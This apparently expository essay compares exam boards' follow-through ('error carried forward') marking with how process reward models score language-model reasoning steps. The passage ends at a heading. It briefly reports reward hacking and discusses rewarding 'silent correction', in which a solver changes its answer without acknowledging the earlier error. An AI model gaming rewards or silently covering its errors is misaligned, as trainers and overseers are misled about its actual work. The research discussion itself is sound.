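# Should reasoning that is valid given an earlier error still earn credit?

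## Marks for working, and rewards for steps of reasoning

Follow-through credit is credit for a step that is right given an earlier wrong result. Examination boards in mathematics and science often give it to students, calling it "follow through" or "error carried forward". Process reward models are AI models trained to score each step of another model's reasoning, and most of their builders withhold this credit.

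Here is a short one. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times its numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. What is the numerator? Call it x. A solver, who could be a student or a language model, writes four lines:

1. The denominator is 3x − 7.
2. So x/(3x − 7) = 3/5.
3. So 5x = 9x − 21.
4. So x = 5.25.

The right answer is 14. The solver miscopied 2/5 as 3/5 in step 2 and made no other mistake. Multiplying out x/(3x − 7) = 3/5 gives 5x = 9x − 21, whose only solution is 5.25. Substituting 5.25 into the fraction gives 5.25/8.75, which is 3/5. *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a 2023 OpenAI paper by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, is the source of the problem and its correct opening lines. The error in step 2 was added for illustration.

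The solution can end in three ways:

- **Uncorrected.** The solver stops at 5.25.
- **Acknowledged correction.** The solver notices the slip (a fractional numerator might prompt a second look), writes that step 2 should have had 2/5, reworks the equation and reaches 14.
- **Silent correction.** The solver writes 14 as the answer, with no comment on the 5.25 just above it.

### Why examiners mark the working

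Marking only final answers would save examiners time, but candidates would lose marks for their working. McGuire, Youngson and colleagues measured how many in *Partial Credit in Mathematics Exams*. In spring 2001 they gave half-hour computer tests to 42 pupils at two Scottish schools who were about to sit their Higher mathematics examination. Thirty-one of the pupils took one test in a version where the computer marked only final answers, and they averaged 3.8 marks out of 20 or 21. When the researchers marked the rough working from the same tests as a paper examiner would, the average rose to 8.5. Marking only final answers had therefore missed more than half of the marks a human marker would have given. The sample is small, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

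The experiment also gives a rough estimate of how much follow-through credit is worth. Another version of the tests broke each question into compulsory steps, and the computer compared the answer to each step with a fixed correct value, so a pupil who got the first step wrong but then used the right method got no marks for the later steps. When the researchers restored that credit by hand, the pupils' lead over matched pupils with paper-style marks rose from about 0.6 to about 1.6 marks, so the credit was worth roughly one mark per test.

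A candidate can also get the right final answer by a wrong method. One question in Pearson's *Mark Scheme (Results)* (2025), for a GCSE mathematics paper (GCSEs are exams that most pupils in England take at about 16), has the answer 384. The intended method is to take the cube root of 512, square it and multiply by 6. A candidate who divides 512 by 4 and multiplies by 3 also gets 384, and Pearson instructs examiners to give that candidate no marks.

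Reasoning is also part of the syllabus in its own right. Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, sets the assessment objectives for GCSE mathematics that all boards share. One objective, listed in the specification from AQA, another English board, is that students should be able to construct chains of reasoning to achieve a given result. A final answer alone is poor evidence that a student can do this.

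So the boards divide a question's marks into method marks, written M, for using a suitable method, and accuracy marks, written A, for getting the right result by it. In an example from AQA's *Notes and guidance* (2024) for a further mathematics certificate, candidates must solve 2(8d − 3) = 5(3d − 7). They get one method mark for expanding either side correctly, a second for a correct equation with both sides expanded, and an accuracy mark for the answer, −29. One student correctly gets as far as 16d − 15d = −35 + 6 but then answers −41. AQA gives both method marks but not the accuracy mark, which examiners write as M1 M1 A0. Another student expands the left side as 16d − 5 instead of 16d − 6 and gets −30. This student loses the second method mark because the equation is wrong. The answer is right for that equation, but the scheme does not offer the accuracy mark on follow-through, so the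 student gets M1 M0 A0.

A plausible mark scheme for the fraction problem would give one method mark for setting up the equation, one for clearing the fractions, and an accuracy mark for 14. AQA treats a miscopied figure more leniently than a wrong expansion. A candidate who genuinely miscopies a figure can keep all the method marks unless the question's mark scheme has a different rule, so the uncorrected solution would get two marks out of three. Other boards are stricter about miscopied figures, and some questions have an accuracy mark that a candidate can earn on follow-through.

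### How a language model earns a reward

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Its developers first train it to predict the next token across a very large body of text. To answer a question, the model computes which tokens are likely to come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. On problems that take several steps, models do better when they write out the steps before the answer, a format called "chain of thought". Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to put each step on its own line so that people could judge the steps separately.

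This way of writing explains why early mistakes tend to spread. Once "3/5" is in the text, it is part of the input for every later token, so the model is likely to continue in a way that agrees with it, as in steps 3 and 4. The question, which gives 2/5, is also still in the input, so the model may correct the error, though it may not.

Next-token prediction alone makes a model imitate its training text. Developers use reinforcement learning to push it towards text that meets some standard. In a common version, the model writes several solutions to the same problem and a scoring procedure gives each solution a number, the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in solutions with above-average rewards more probable and the tokens in the others less probable. Over many thousands of rounds, the model tends to produce more of whatever the scoring procedure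 happens to favour, because the developers' standard reaches the model in this process only through the reward.

The simplest scoring procedure checks only the final answer. This is called an outcome reward. In the plain form given in *TDRM* (2025), a paper on reward models, a correct output gets 1 and an incorrect one gets 0. An outcome reward is easy to compute wherever a computer can check the answer, but it doesn't show which step caused success or failure, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

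In the fraction problem, the uncorrected solution gets 0, so training makes its good first step less probable along with the miscopied second one. The acknowledged correction and the silent correction both get 1, so training makes everything in them more probable, including the miscopied fraction. Much of this noise averages out over many samples, because a good first step appears more often in solutions that succeed. But if acknowledged and silent corrections are equally likely to reach 14, an outcome reward won't favour the acknowledged one, however many samples are averaged.

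A process reward model, or PRM, scores each step of a solution. To build theirs, Lightman and colleagues had people label each step positive, negative or neutral. The released data set has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The researchers then trained a language model to predict the label at the end of each step. Given a new solution, the model estimates the probability that each line is correct. The method is also used outside mathematics. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, includes models that score an AI system's use of tools or its turns in a conversation.

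The score of a step has more than one definition. Lightman and colleagues define it as the probability that the step is correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines it as the probability that the solution so far will lead to a correct final answer. In the fraction problem, a good PRM using the first definition should give the miscopied step 2 a score near zero. Under the second, the score should depend on how often the model writing the solution would correct its error. It is less obvious how either kind of PRM should score steps 3 and 4, and data set builders score such steps differently.

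The four step scores also have to be combined into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, which gives the probability that every step is correct. The textbook's formula for a process reward adds them. In a made-up example, a PRM scores step 1 at 0.95 and step 2 at 0.05. It might then credit steps 3 and 4 with 0.9 each, or mark them down to 0.05 each.

| | Steps 3 and 4 credited | Steps 3 and 4 not credited |
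|---|---|---|
| Product of the four scores | 0.04 | 0.0001 |
| Sum of the four scores | 2.8 | 1.1 |

If the reward is the product of the step scores, the decision about steps 3 and 4 hardly matters, because a solution with four good steps at 0.9 each would get 0.66, which is more than this one gets either way. If the reward is the sum, crediting those two steps more than doubles it.

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) divides the uses of PRMs into two. One is choosing among finished solutions, where the model writes many attempts at a problem and the PRM picks the one it scores highest. Lightman and colleagues used their PRM only in this way, not for reinforcement learning. They tested it on questions from recent American school examinations and mathematics competitions, with 100 attempts per question. It picked a solution with the right final answer 72.9%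 of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers alone and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

The other use of PRMs is to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. Zheng and colleagues trace this use to Math-Shepherd, an early system whose developers rewarded a model for each intermediate step so that it could learn even when it rarely reached a right answer. It is hard to establish how much the leading companies rely on PRMs in training. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on outcome rewards only, while OpenAI is thought to have combined outcome and step rewards for its reasoning models but has not published its method.

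### Credit as a report and credit as an incentive

AI and human graders can find the same error and still disagree about how much credit the later work deserves. In one case in *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a test of AI judges on real students' work, a student simplified a function incorrectly and used the result in the rest of the proof. Gemini, Google's model, found the error, applied "error carried forward" to the later steps, and gave 11 marks out of 14. Under the human rubric, the error invalidated the proof that followed, and the student received nine fewer marks.

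For PRMs, asking whether the later steps are good work may not be enough to settle such cases, because credit can serve two different purposes.

An examination mark is mainly a report to teachers, universities and employers of what the candidate can do, and the boards describe it in those terms. Pearson (2025) tells examiners of its international papers that they must reward candidates for what they have shown they can do. Under Qualifications Scotland's *Question Paper Finalised Marking Instructions* (2026), candidates accumulate marks by demonstrating skills, knowledge and understanding, and examiners must mark all the working that follows an error. Cambridge International's *Science mark scheme terms for teachers* adds that, in fairness, a learner should not be penalised more than once for the same mistake. The script is finished before it is marked, so the mark cannot change what is in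 it. As a report, the mark should be judged by its accuracy. Whether two marks out of three is the right score for the uncorrected solution depends on how well that score describes a person who can set up and solve such an equation but copied a number wrongly on this occasion.

A reward in training is an incentive. It is meant to change what the model writes next time, and it would work just as well if no one ever looked at it. It can be judged only by the model that training produces. A reward can describe a solution accurately and still teach something its designers did not want, if the model can earn it in a way that defeats its purpose. Researchers call this reward hacking, and according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, process rewards are easier to hack than outcome rewards when they are badly specified. For the fraction problem, the question is how thousands of rounds of rewarding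 steps like 3 and 4, or of giving them nothing, would change what the model writes.

Both students' marks and models' scores can serve as reports or as incentives. Pupils practise on past papers and learn from the mark schemes that written working earns marks, so examination marks are incentives too, though they act slowly and pupils have other reasons to get things right. When a PRM is used only to pick the best of 100 finished solutions, its scores serve as a report. They don't change the model that wrote the solutions unless somebody later uses the chosen ones as training data.

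The right way to treat steps 3 and 4 may therefore differ between an exam and a training run. It may also depend on whether the PRM is used to rank solutions or to train the model that writes them.

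## When a step is valid but its premise is wrong

Steps 3 and 4 of the fraction problem are both false, although the solver makes no mistake in either. The true numerator is 14, and 5 × 14 does not equal 9 × 14 − 21. Calling the steps "right" would ignore that they are false, and calling them "wrong" would ignore that the solver made no mistake in them, so describing them takes four terms.

A step is *locally valid* if it follows from the lines it uses, whether or not those lines are correct. The question counts as a line. A step is *sound* if it is locally valid and the lines it uses are correct. A *native error* is a mistake made in the step itself, such as a miscalculation or a miscopied number. An *inherited error* is a locally valid step that is wrong because a line it uses is wrong.

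| Step | Lines it uses | Does it follow from them? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The denominator is 3x − 7 | The question | Yes | Sound |
| 2. x/(3x − 7) = 3/5 | The question and step 1 | No, the question gives 2/5 | Native error |
| 3. 5x = 9x − 21 | Step 2 | Yes | Inherited error |
| 4. x = 5.25 | Step 3 | Yes | Inherited error |

A step can also be true by luck. If a solution wrongly finds x = 5.25 when the correct value is 14, it can still correctly conclude that x is greater than 5. That step is locally valid, but it isn't sound because its premise is false.

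Some researchers divide native errors further. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses the same fraction problem with the same miscopied 3/5. It calls the miscopying an ungrounded step because it conflicts with the question. The solver then miscalculates 5x = 9x − 20, which is an invalid step, and correctly derives x = 5 from that equation, which is a propagated error. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025), a survey, makes a similar distinction between groundedness and validity. The distinction matters little for deciding who gets credit, because the solver makes a fresh mistake in both the ungrounded step and the invalid one.

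Several papers describe the correctness of steps after an error as unclear. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) calls it "ill-defined". *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) gives the example of a model that drops the brackets from a logical expression and then properly simplifies the altered expression. Its researchers couldn't say whether to judge the later steps locally or by their contribution to the answer, so they cut every solution off at its first error. ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding errors in solutions, reflects a similar view. The ambiguity is in the word "correct", which can mean that a step follows from the previous one or that what it states is true. Step 3 follows from step 2, but 5x = 9x − 21 is false of the number the question asks for. Both facts are definite, and the open question is which should decide the credit.

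Step 3 can be written as a conditional: if x/(3x − 7) = 3/5, then 5x = 9x − 21. This conditional is true, but the solver asserted only the second half, which is false. A grader who gives follow-through credit for step 3 is giving it for the conditional.

### Conditional reliability

The philosopher Alvin Goldman met the same problem in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). He argued that a belief is justified when it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. Ordinary perception is reliable in this sense, unlike wishful thinking. Reasoning doesn't fit the definition well, because we can't expect even excellent reasoning to produce true beliefs from false premises. Goldman therefore required only that reasoning be *conditionally reliable*, meaning that when it starts from true beliefs, enough of the beliefs it produces are also true.

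Steps 3 and 4 seem to come from such a process. If the solver had started from 2/5, the same algebra would have given 5x = 6x − 14 and then x = 14.

Local validity is a relation between lines on a page, so it differs from reliability, which is a property of a process over many uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes a man, Arthur, who justifiably believes two things that together imply a third. He reaches the third through confused reasoning that happens to give the right conclusion, so his new belief isn't justified, even though it follows from the other two. One valid step is therefore only some evidence that a solver can multiply out an equation, and a run of valid steps on different problems is much better evidence.

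Goldman thought conditional reliability was not enough for an inference to produce a justified belief; the beliefs it starts from must be justified too. He saw the appeal of calling a conclusion justified when someone reasons impeccably from partly unjustified beliefs, since the person did as well as could be expected from that starting point. He named this view "Terminal-Phase Reliabilism" and set it aside as less closely related to knowledge, which requires the belief's entire history to be sound. Follow-through credit is very close to terminal-phase reliabilism applied to marking, because the marker looks at the last step and ignores where it started.

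Goldman's full theory is still more lenient than soundness in one respect. It allows a false belief to be justified if a generally reliable process produced it. Reading a number off a page is generally reliable, so if the solver read the question with ordinary care and still saw 3/5, the beliefs in 3/5 and 5.25 may both have been justified. Neither is sound, because soundness requires correct premises, not just well-founded ones.

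Goldman also noted, in a footnote, that a long series of reliable processes can be very unreliable as a whole. If a solver gets each step right 95% of the time, independently, a 20-step solution is free of native errors only about 36% of the time. So a solver whose steps are almost always locally valid can still get most long problems wrong.

### Which earlier lines a step uses

A step inherits an earlier error only if it relies on it. Suppose the solver adds a fifth line: "The denominator can't be zero, so x isn't 7/3." This line comes three lines after the miscopied fraction, but it relies only on step 1 and is sound. A first-error rule would still deny it credit.

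Long solutions often contain valid steps that rest on a wrong premise. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) mapped 1,260 solutions by five language models, about 248,000 steps, using another model to identify which earlier steps each step drew on. One model, QwQ, averaged 456 steps on competition mathematics problems. Yet the average number of links into a step was between 1.3 and 2.0 for every model and type of task. In solutions by models trained for long reasoning, most erroneous steps played no part in deriving the final answer. A step's position in such a solution is therefore weak evidence of whether it inherited an error.

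To find out which steps did, we need to know what each step depends on. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) defines a step's premises as a set of earlier steps that is enough on its own to verify the step, but would not be if any member were removed. Drawing an arrow to each step from each of its premises turns the solution into a graph. In the fraction problem, the arrows run from the question to step 1, from the question and step 1 to step 2, from step 2 to step 3, and from step 3 to step 4.

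Their procedure has three stages:

1. A language model lists the premises of every step.
2. A language model looks for native errors. It checks the calculations in a step with nothing else in view, then checks whether the step is consistent with its premises. Using a wrong value for an earlier quantity counts as a logical inconsistency, so the miscopied 3/5 would fail here.
3. A program follows the arrows. If a step has passed both checks but one of its premises is wrong, the program labels it an "accumulation error", which is the paper's name for an inherited error.

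Under the paper's definition, a step is correct only if its premises are correct, so a step that relies on an accumulation error is also incorrect. Otherwise, step 4 would count as correct, because its only premise, step 3, contains no new mistake.

To test the procedure, Mukherjee and colleagues collected 607 solutions to school and competition problems, including 190 in which they had planted errors. A stronger model, OpenAI's o1-preview, labelled 764 steps as native errors and 741 as accumulation errors, so about half of the wrong steps were wrong only because of an earlier error. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 71 and found problems with five of the error labels.

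They then asked weaker models to find the errors, showing them either everything written so far or only the premises of the step being checked. Showing only the premises raised accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points, according to the paper's summary. GPT-4o, for instance, went from 68.5% to 79.8% on grade-school problems. There were exceptions, such as the smallest Llama model, which fell from 60.2% to 54.9% on competition problems.

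The change was largest for inherited errors. In wrong solutions to the grade-school problems, GPT-4o identified 13% of these errors when it saw the whole solution and 45% when it worked from premises. Its accuracy on correct steps fell from 96% to 94%. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the failures to a general bias towards marking steps as correct. If they are right, a model that reads a whole solution often gives follow-through credit without being asked to.

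Other researchers use similar graphs. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) builds a tree of premises so that users can trace how an error spread, and *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) draws an arrow only where one answer needs another as input. All of these graphs describe the written text. The second paper states that it does not diagnose the model's hidden reasoning, and Lee and colleagues found that causal links measured between steps did not match the links in the text. A model might write step 3 as if it came from step 2 but compute it some other way. This hardly matters to an examiner, who has only the script to mark, but it matters more to someone who wants to infer from the text what a model can do.

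### Scoring a step only from sound ones

Following arrows works well when each step is plainly right or wrong, but a checker is often unsure. You and colleagues designed a method called ARES, short for Autoregressive Reasoning Entailment Stability, that carries the uncertainty forward. It needs an entailment model, which takes some premises and a conclusion and returns the probability that the conclusion follows. In their main experiments this was a language model with suitable instructions. ARES works like this:

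1. Separate the facts given in the question, called base claims, from the claims that the solver derives.
2. Have the entailment model score the first derived claim from the base claims.
3. Keep that claim as a premise with a probability equal to its score. A claim that scores 0.8 stays in 80% of the time.
4. Score the next claim from the base claims and whichever derived claims have stayed in. Keep or drop it in the same way, and continue to the end.
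5. Repeat the whole run many times and average the scores that each claim received.

The average estimates the claim's stability score, τ. For the k-th derived claim, Cₖ, the exact value is

τₖ = Σ Pr[α] · E(C(α), Cₖ)

where α is one possible selection of the earlier claims, C(α) is the list of claims in that selection, Pr[α] is the probability of ending up with it, and E is the entailment model. The sum runs over every possible selection. Since the number of selections doubles with each extra claim, ARES samples them instead. For a solution with ten derived claims, 265 runs are enough to bring all ten estimates within 0.1 of their exact values with 90% probability.

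Suppose we give the steps of the fraction problem made-up entailment scores and treat the question's facts as certain. Step 1 follows from the question, so it scores 1. Step 2 doesn't, and scores 0.05. Step 3 follows if step 2 is among the premises and not otherwise, so it scores 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05. Step 4 depends on step 3 in the same way and also scores 0.05.

You et al. compare ARES with a simpler method, Entail-Prev, that scores each claim from the base claims and all the earlier derived claims, including the wrong ones. If the entailment model checks step 3 against step 2 and step 4 against step 3, steps 1 to 4 score 1, 0.05, 1 and 1. Entail-Prev implements the follow-through standard, so the comparison is also relevant to whether valid steps after an error should earn credit.

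The largest difference came on ClaimTrees, a set of synthetic puzzles in which a solver applies rules such as "from AZ, derive DG". The researchers deleted one rule that the solution needed, which left the step using it and everything built on that step unsupported. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of errors a method catches with the share of its flagged steps that are actually errors. With GPT-4o-mini as the entailment model, ARES scored 90.3%, 27.6 points above the next best method, and Entail-Prev scored 49.1%. On chains of 50 steps, ARES still scored about 89% and Entail-Prev 34%.

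The gap between ARES and Entail-Prev comes from how they treat inherited errors, so it doesn't show that Entail-Prev is bad at checking logic. In one of the puzzles, the solver uses a rule that doesn't exist to get from AZ to SG, then a real rule to get from SG to C6. Both methods give the first move 0. ARES also gives the second move 0, but Entail-Prev gives it 1. The answer key requires soundness, so it counts the second move as an error and Entail-Prev loses marks. An examiner who gave follow-through credit would lose marks in the same places. When the researchers planted errors that no later step used, the two methods did about equally well, with F1 scores between 0.96 and 1.00.

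ARES had no such lead on *PRMBench* (2025), whose creators altered worked solutions to introduce circular reasoning, contradictions between steps and other faults. With GPT-4o-mini, ARES scored 0.640, and an ordinary model judge, which read the whole solution and marked every step at once, scored 0.643. With a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the judge scored 0.675 and ARES 0.636. You and colleagues explain that few errors propagate in more natural data, and that the annotators didn't always label the ones that did. That seems plausible, but it also means that ARES has shown a large advantage mainly on puzzles designed to produce one.

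They also used PRMBench to test how often each method chose an original solution over its altered version. When they averaged the scores of all the steps, Entail-Prev chose the original 79% of the time and ARES 73%, a difference within the margin of error. When they used only the last step's score, ARES got 66% and Entail-Prev 24%. (Choosing at random would get 50%, so ties probably counted as failures.) The last step of an altered solution often follows from the line before it, so Entail-Prev can still give it a high score. Ranking solutions by follow-through scores therefore requires counting the native error's low score too.

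### When "valid given the error" is not enough

Even if a marker can reliably tell which steps are locally valid, three kinds of case show that not all of them should earn credit: reasoning from a contradiction, an error that makes the remaining work trivial, and an absurd result that the solver had the means to reject. Errors that cancel and false assumptions made on purpose also cause trouble for marking rules, but they aren't reasons to stop giving credit for local validity.

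The fraction is 2/5 in the question but 3/5 in step 2. A solver who uses both values can write 2/5 = 3/5, so 2 = 3, so 0 = 1. Multiplying both sides by x − 14 gives 0 = x − 14, and therefore x = 14. Every step after the miscopied fraction is valid, and the answer is right. But multiplying by x − 100 instead would give x = 100 by equally valid steps. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so after this point a grader can't use validity to tell good work from bad.

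Checking a step against only the lines it uses avoids much of the problem. Step 3 in the original solution uses step 2 but not the 2/5 in the question, so its premises don't contradict each other. Entail-Prev is more exposed because its premises always include both the question and the mistake. A strictly logical entailment model would then have to approve every later line, though a language model is unlikely to be so strict. But no choice of premises helps if a solver uses both fractions. It is better to reward the solver for noticing the contradiction. *Conflict-Aware Fusion* (2025) outlines a way to do this with Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Given that Socrates is a man, that all men are mortal and that Socrates is not mortal, a model would be rewarded for proving that the premises conflict. It would get −1 for going on to claim that the statement it was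 asked about was true.

An early error can make the rest of a problem trivial. Suppose the solver loses the 3x in step 1 and writes that the denominator is 7. The equation becomes x/7 = 2/5, and one multiplication gives x = 2.8. That step is locally valid, but the problem was meant to test whether the solver could handle an equation with the unknown on both sides, and this solver never had to. A step is either valid or not, so validity doesn't measure how much the step achieves. For this reason, examination boards limit follow-through marks when an error has made the later work easier.

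People who build training data have run into the same difficulty. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) counts a step as an error if it derives something already established, even though the step is locally valid, because it makes no progress. By contrast, *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about sound recordings, can count a later step as correct if it merely restates an earlier mistake, but counts it as wrong if it uses the mistake to get further, such as choosing an answer because of a dog bark that isn't in the recording. That convention makes sense for tracking the damage an error does, but it measures skill backwards, since a solver who only repeats the wrong claim scores better than one who reasons from it.

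If x were a number of people, 5.25 would be impossible, and the solver should have noticed that something had gone wrong, even though step 4 would still follow from step 3. Goldman discusses a parallel case. Jones has genuine memories of being seven, but his parents tell him, falsely, that almost all his memories of that time are mistaken. He has excellent reason to trust them, yet he keeps believing his memories. Goldman judges these beliefs unjustified, even though a reliable process produced them, because Jones ignored evidence that should have stopped him. Goldman therefore proposed that justification also requires that the believer had no other reliable process available that would have led him to give up the belief.

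By that condition, the solver deserves credit for getting from 5x = 9x − 21 to x = 5.25, but none for offering 5.25 people as the answer. Boards, too, restrict credit for absurd results. Taken strictly, though, the condition would make almost no wrong solution to an equation excusable, because a solver can nearly always substitute the value back into the original equation. Here, 5.25 would give 3/5 where the question has 2/5. Goldman admitted that "available" was vague and didn't think people must use every process open to them. He had in mind processes such as recalling evidence one already has and working out what it implies. Recognizing that there can't be 5.25 people clearly fits that description. A wrong but reasonable-looking number is harder to classify, because the solver could check it against the 2/5 in the question but has nothing to prompt them to do so.

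Suppose the solver again writes 3/5 in step 2, but then writes 5x = 6x − 14 in step 3 and gets x = 14. The equation in step 3 follows from the question but not from step 2. A reader can't tell whether the solver made a second slip that undid the first, or looked back at the question and corrected the fraction without saying so.

The methods above would score this solution differently. If the premise graph links step 3 to step 2, Mukherjee and colleagues' procedure should label step 3 a native error and x = 14 an accumulation error, although both lines are true. ARES would most likely drop step 2, find that 5x = 6x − 14 follows from the question and step 1, and give both lines high scores. A marker using local validity would refuse credit for step 3, if it rests on step 2, but give credit for solving the equation correctly afterwards, which seems fair. The case is a bigger problem for marking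 only final answers, which would give this solution full credit. Flawed solutions with right answers are common. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* cites a finding from ProcessBench that they reach 51.8% on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. Some of these solutions contain mistakes that no later step uses, rather than errors that cancel.

**A false assumption made on purpose.** To show that x/(3x − 7) can never equal 1/3, suppose that it does. Then 3x = 3x − 7, so 0 = −7, which is impossible. This proof by contradiction is valid, even though all three equations are false. If a marker treats the supposition as a mistake, a first-error rule gives no credit for the rest of the proof. ARES, applied mechanically, would also go wrong here. It would drop the supposition from the premises because it doesn't follow from anything earlier, and then drop the next lines because they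 depend on it. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by giving assumptions their own label, which marks the lines that depend on them.

Steps that follow from a false premise can still earn full credit when the solver has presented the premise as a supposition. If the solver had begun steps 3 and 4 with "suppose the fraction were 3/5", the algebra would be the same, and nobody would call those steps errors.

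## How examination boards award follow-through marks

An examiner gives follow-through credit by marking the later work as if the candidate's wrong value were right. Most boards do this in some questions. The credit depends on the type of mark, and a candidate can lose it if the error made the rest of the question easier, if the answer is impossible, or if the examiner can't see any working.

### Which marks survive an error

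After an earlier error, candidates can earn method marks more easily than accuracy marks, because they can still apply a suitable method to a wrong number. At AQA, a candidate can earn an accuracy mark from a wrong value only where the mark scheme has the code A1ft instead of A1. A note beside the code lists the earlier marks the candidate needs.

AQA illustrates this with matrices, which are grids of numbers (written here with a slash between rows). Candidates have to find the matrix 12 6 / 3 0 and multiply it by 2 0 / −1 5, which gives 18 30 / 6 0. Finding the first matrix earns a B mark, an accuracy mark that doesn't depend on the method. Getting at least two of the four entries right when multiplying earns a method mark, and the product earns a follow-through accuracy mark (A1ft). A candidate who lost the B mark but earned the method mark can get the A1ft by multiplying their own wrong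 matrix correctly.

| Candidate's first matrix | Candidate's product | Marks |
|---|---|---|
| 12 6 / 3 0 (correct) | 18 30 / 5 8 (two entries wrong) | B1 M1 A0 |
| 12 0 / 6 2 (wrong) | 24 0 / 10 10 (right for that matrix) | B0 M1 A1ft |
| 12 3 / 0 6 (wrong) | 21 15 / −6 5 (the 5 should be 30) | B0 M1 A0ft |

A candidate who starts from a wrong matrix and multiplies it correctly gets two marks out of three, as does one who finds the right matrix and then makes a slip. Nobody can get full marks by this route, because the follow-through mark is available only after the candidate has lost another mark. If AQA had set the two steps as parts (a) and (b), though, the second candidate could have got full marks for part (b).

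The division into parts matters even more at the International Baccalaureate, which runs a diploma for schools around the world. Its rules for examiners appear in the specimen papers for its current course, *Mathematics* (2019). A candidate who takes a wrong answer from one part and uses it correctly in the next can earn follow-through marks there, including accuracy marks. Within a part, any later work that uses an error can earn method marks but not accuracy marks.

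In one specimen question, candidates integrate to find an area in terms of a constant k, set the area equal to 3 and solve for k. A candidate who integrates wrongly can still earn the method mark for setting "their expression" equal to 3, but not the last accuracy mark, which is for k = 5/24. If the integral had been the answer to an earlier part, the candidate could still have earned that last mark. The mathematics is the same either way, so the credit depends partly on how the question is divided into parts.

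Some marks are unavailable to a candidate who has made a mistake. Pearson Edexcel's *General Marking Guidance* for A-level mathematics uses "cao" for marks that need the correct answer and "cso" for marks that need a whole part without errors. A candidate can earn an accuracy mark only after earning the method mark it belongs to. In Cambridge International physics, some marks depend on a method mark, and a learner who misses the method mark can't earn them. For those marks, an early mistake has the same effect as under a first-error rule.

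Separating method from accuracy also means deciding which kind of mistake a candidate has made, which isn't always obvious. In its guidance for teachers, Pearson Edexcel (2024) says its mechanics examiners treat leaving g, the acceleration due to gravity, out of an equation for forces as an accuracy error, but leaving out the mass as a method error. Both candidates have left one factor out of a product, but only the second loses the method mark.

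### Own figures in accounting

Each total in a set of accounts depends on earlier figures, so one wrong entry near the top makes almost everything below it wrong. Accounting examiners therefore use the "own figure" rule, which awards the mark for a total if the candidate has calculated it correctly from their own earlier figures. Cambridge International's *Cambridge IGCSE (9–1) Accounting Paper 2 Specimen Mark Scheme* (2024) makes this the default and notes any exceptions. The same board has the opposite default in science, where error carried forward applies only to marks annotated "e.c.f."

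In one question in the accounting specimen, the rule can make a difference of six marks out of 14. Candidates draw up a factory's manufacturing account and then work out its gross profit. Direct wages of $37,290 earn one mark. The wages are part of the prime cost, so they also affect the cost of production, the cost of sales and the gross profit. Six later figures, including subtotals, depend on the wages and carry one mark each, and Cambridge accepts own figures for all six. A candidate who gets the wages wrong but makes no other mistake scores 13, and would score 7 if each mark required the correct figure.

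AQA's *A-level Accounting Paper 1 Financial Accounting Mark scheme* (2023) limits the own figure rule when an account contains "alien" items, meaning items that don't belong in it. A student who leaves out an entry, or enters the wrong amount for a valid one, can still earn the mark for balancing the account, but a student who includes an alien item can't. In a question on a company's statement of changes in equity, the last row can earn its mark with wrong figures if the arithmetic is right and the statement contains nothing extraneous, such as a dividend proposed but not yet paid. AQA is treating a wrong number as one mistake, but a wrong kind of item as a misunderstanding that also affects the total.

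AQA extends the rule to written answers. Students who make errors in preparing accounts still get credit for an interpretation that fits their own figures. OxfordAQA's *International GCSE Accounting additional specimen paper 2 mark scheme* (2025) also has an own figure rule.

Follow-through is also separate from giving part marks for an incomplete step. The *March 2026 role simulation mark plan* (2026), for an exam set by ICAEW, a professional body for chartered accountants, allowed no partial marks but applied the own figure rule to calculations.

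### Deciding point by point

The College Board runs the Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take for university credit. Its *AP Calculus BC Scoring Guidelines* (2025) assign each question nine points, each for a particular piece of work. The College Board decides point by point whether a wrong answer that is consistent with an earlier error can earn credit, rather than applying a general rule.

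One question gives the equation dy/dx = (3 − x)y² and asks for the second derivative at the point (1, −1). The correct answer is −9. Candidates can earn one point for using the product rule, one for using the chain rule, and one for the answer. A candidate who uses the chain rule but not the product rule might write −2y · dy/dx, which equals 4 at that point, and can still earn the answer point for 4. A candidate who uses the product rule but forgets the chain rule can't earn the answer point with any value.

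The College Board does not explain why it treats them differently. A plausible reason is that a candidate who omits the chain rule has less left to do, because the chain rule introduces a dy/dx term that the candidate must then evaluate.

Later parts of the question are marked more generously. Candidates use their derivatives to build a polynomial that approximates the function, and they can earn both points for it even if the derivatives they "imported" from the first part are wrong. Other questions on the same paper are marked more strictly. In one, candidates estimate an area by adding three products, each with two factors. A candidate who gets one of the six factors wrong keeps the point for the form of the sum but can't earn the point for its value, even if they add the products correctly.

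An older practice question comes closer to the fraction problem. In the College Board's *AP Calculus AB Digital Exam Practice Scoring Guidelines* (2021), candidates need a rate of 1,900 cubic feet per hour. Candidates who instead use 100, a rate in tons per hour, lose the point for the rate but can earn the next point for the answer that follows from 100, which is about 0.48 instead of 9.07. The College Board therefore allows the answer point for a wrong final answer, which AQA never does with a plain A1 mark.

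### When an error makes the work easier

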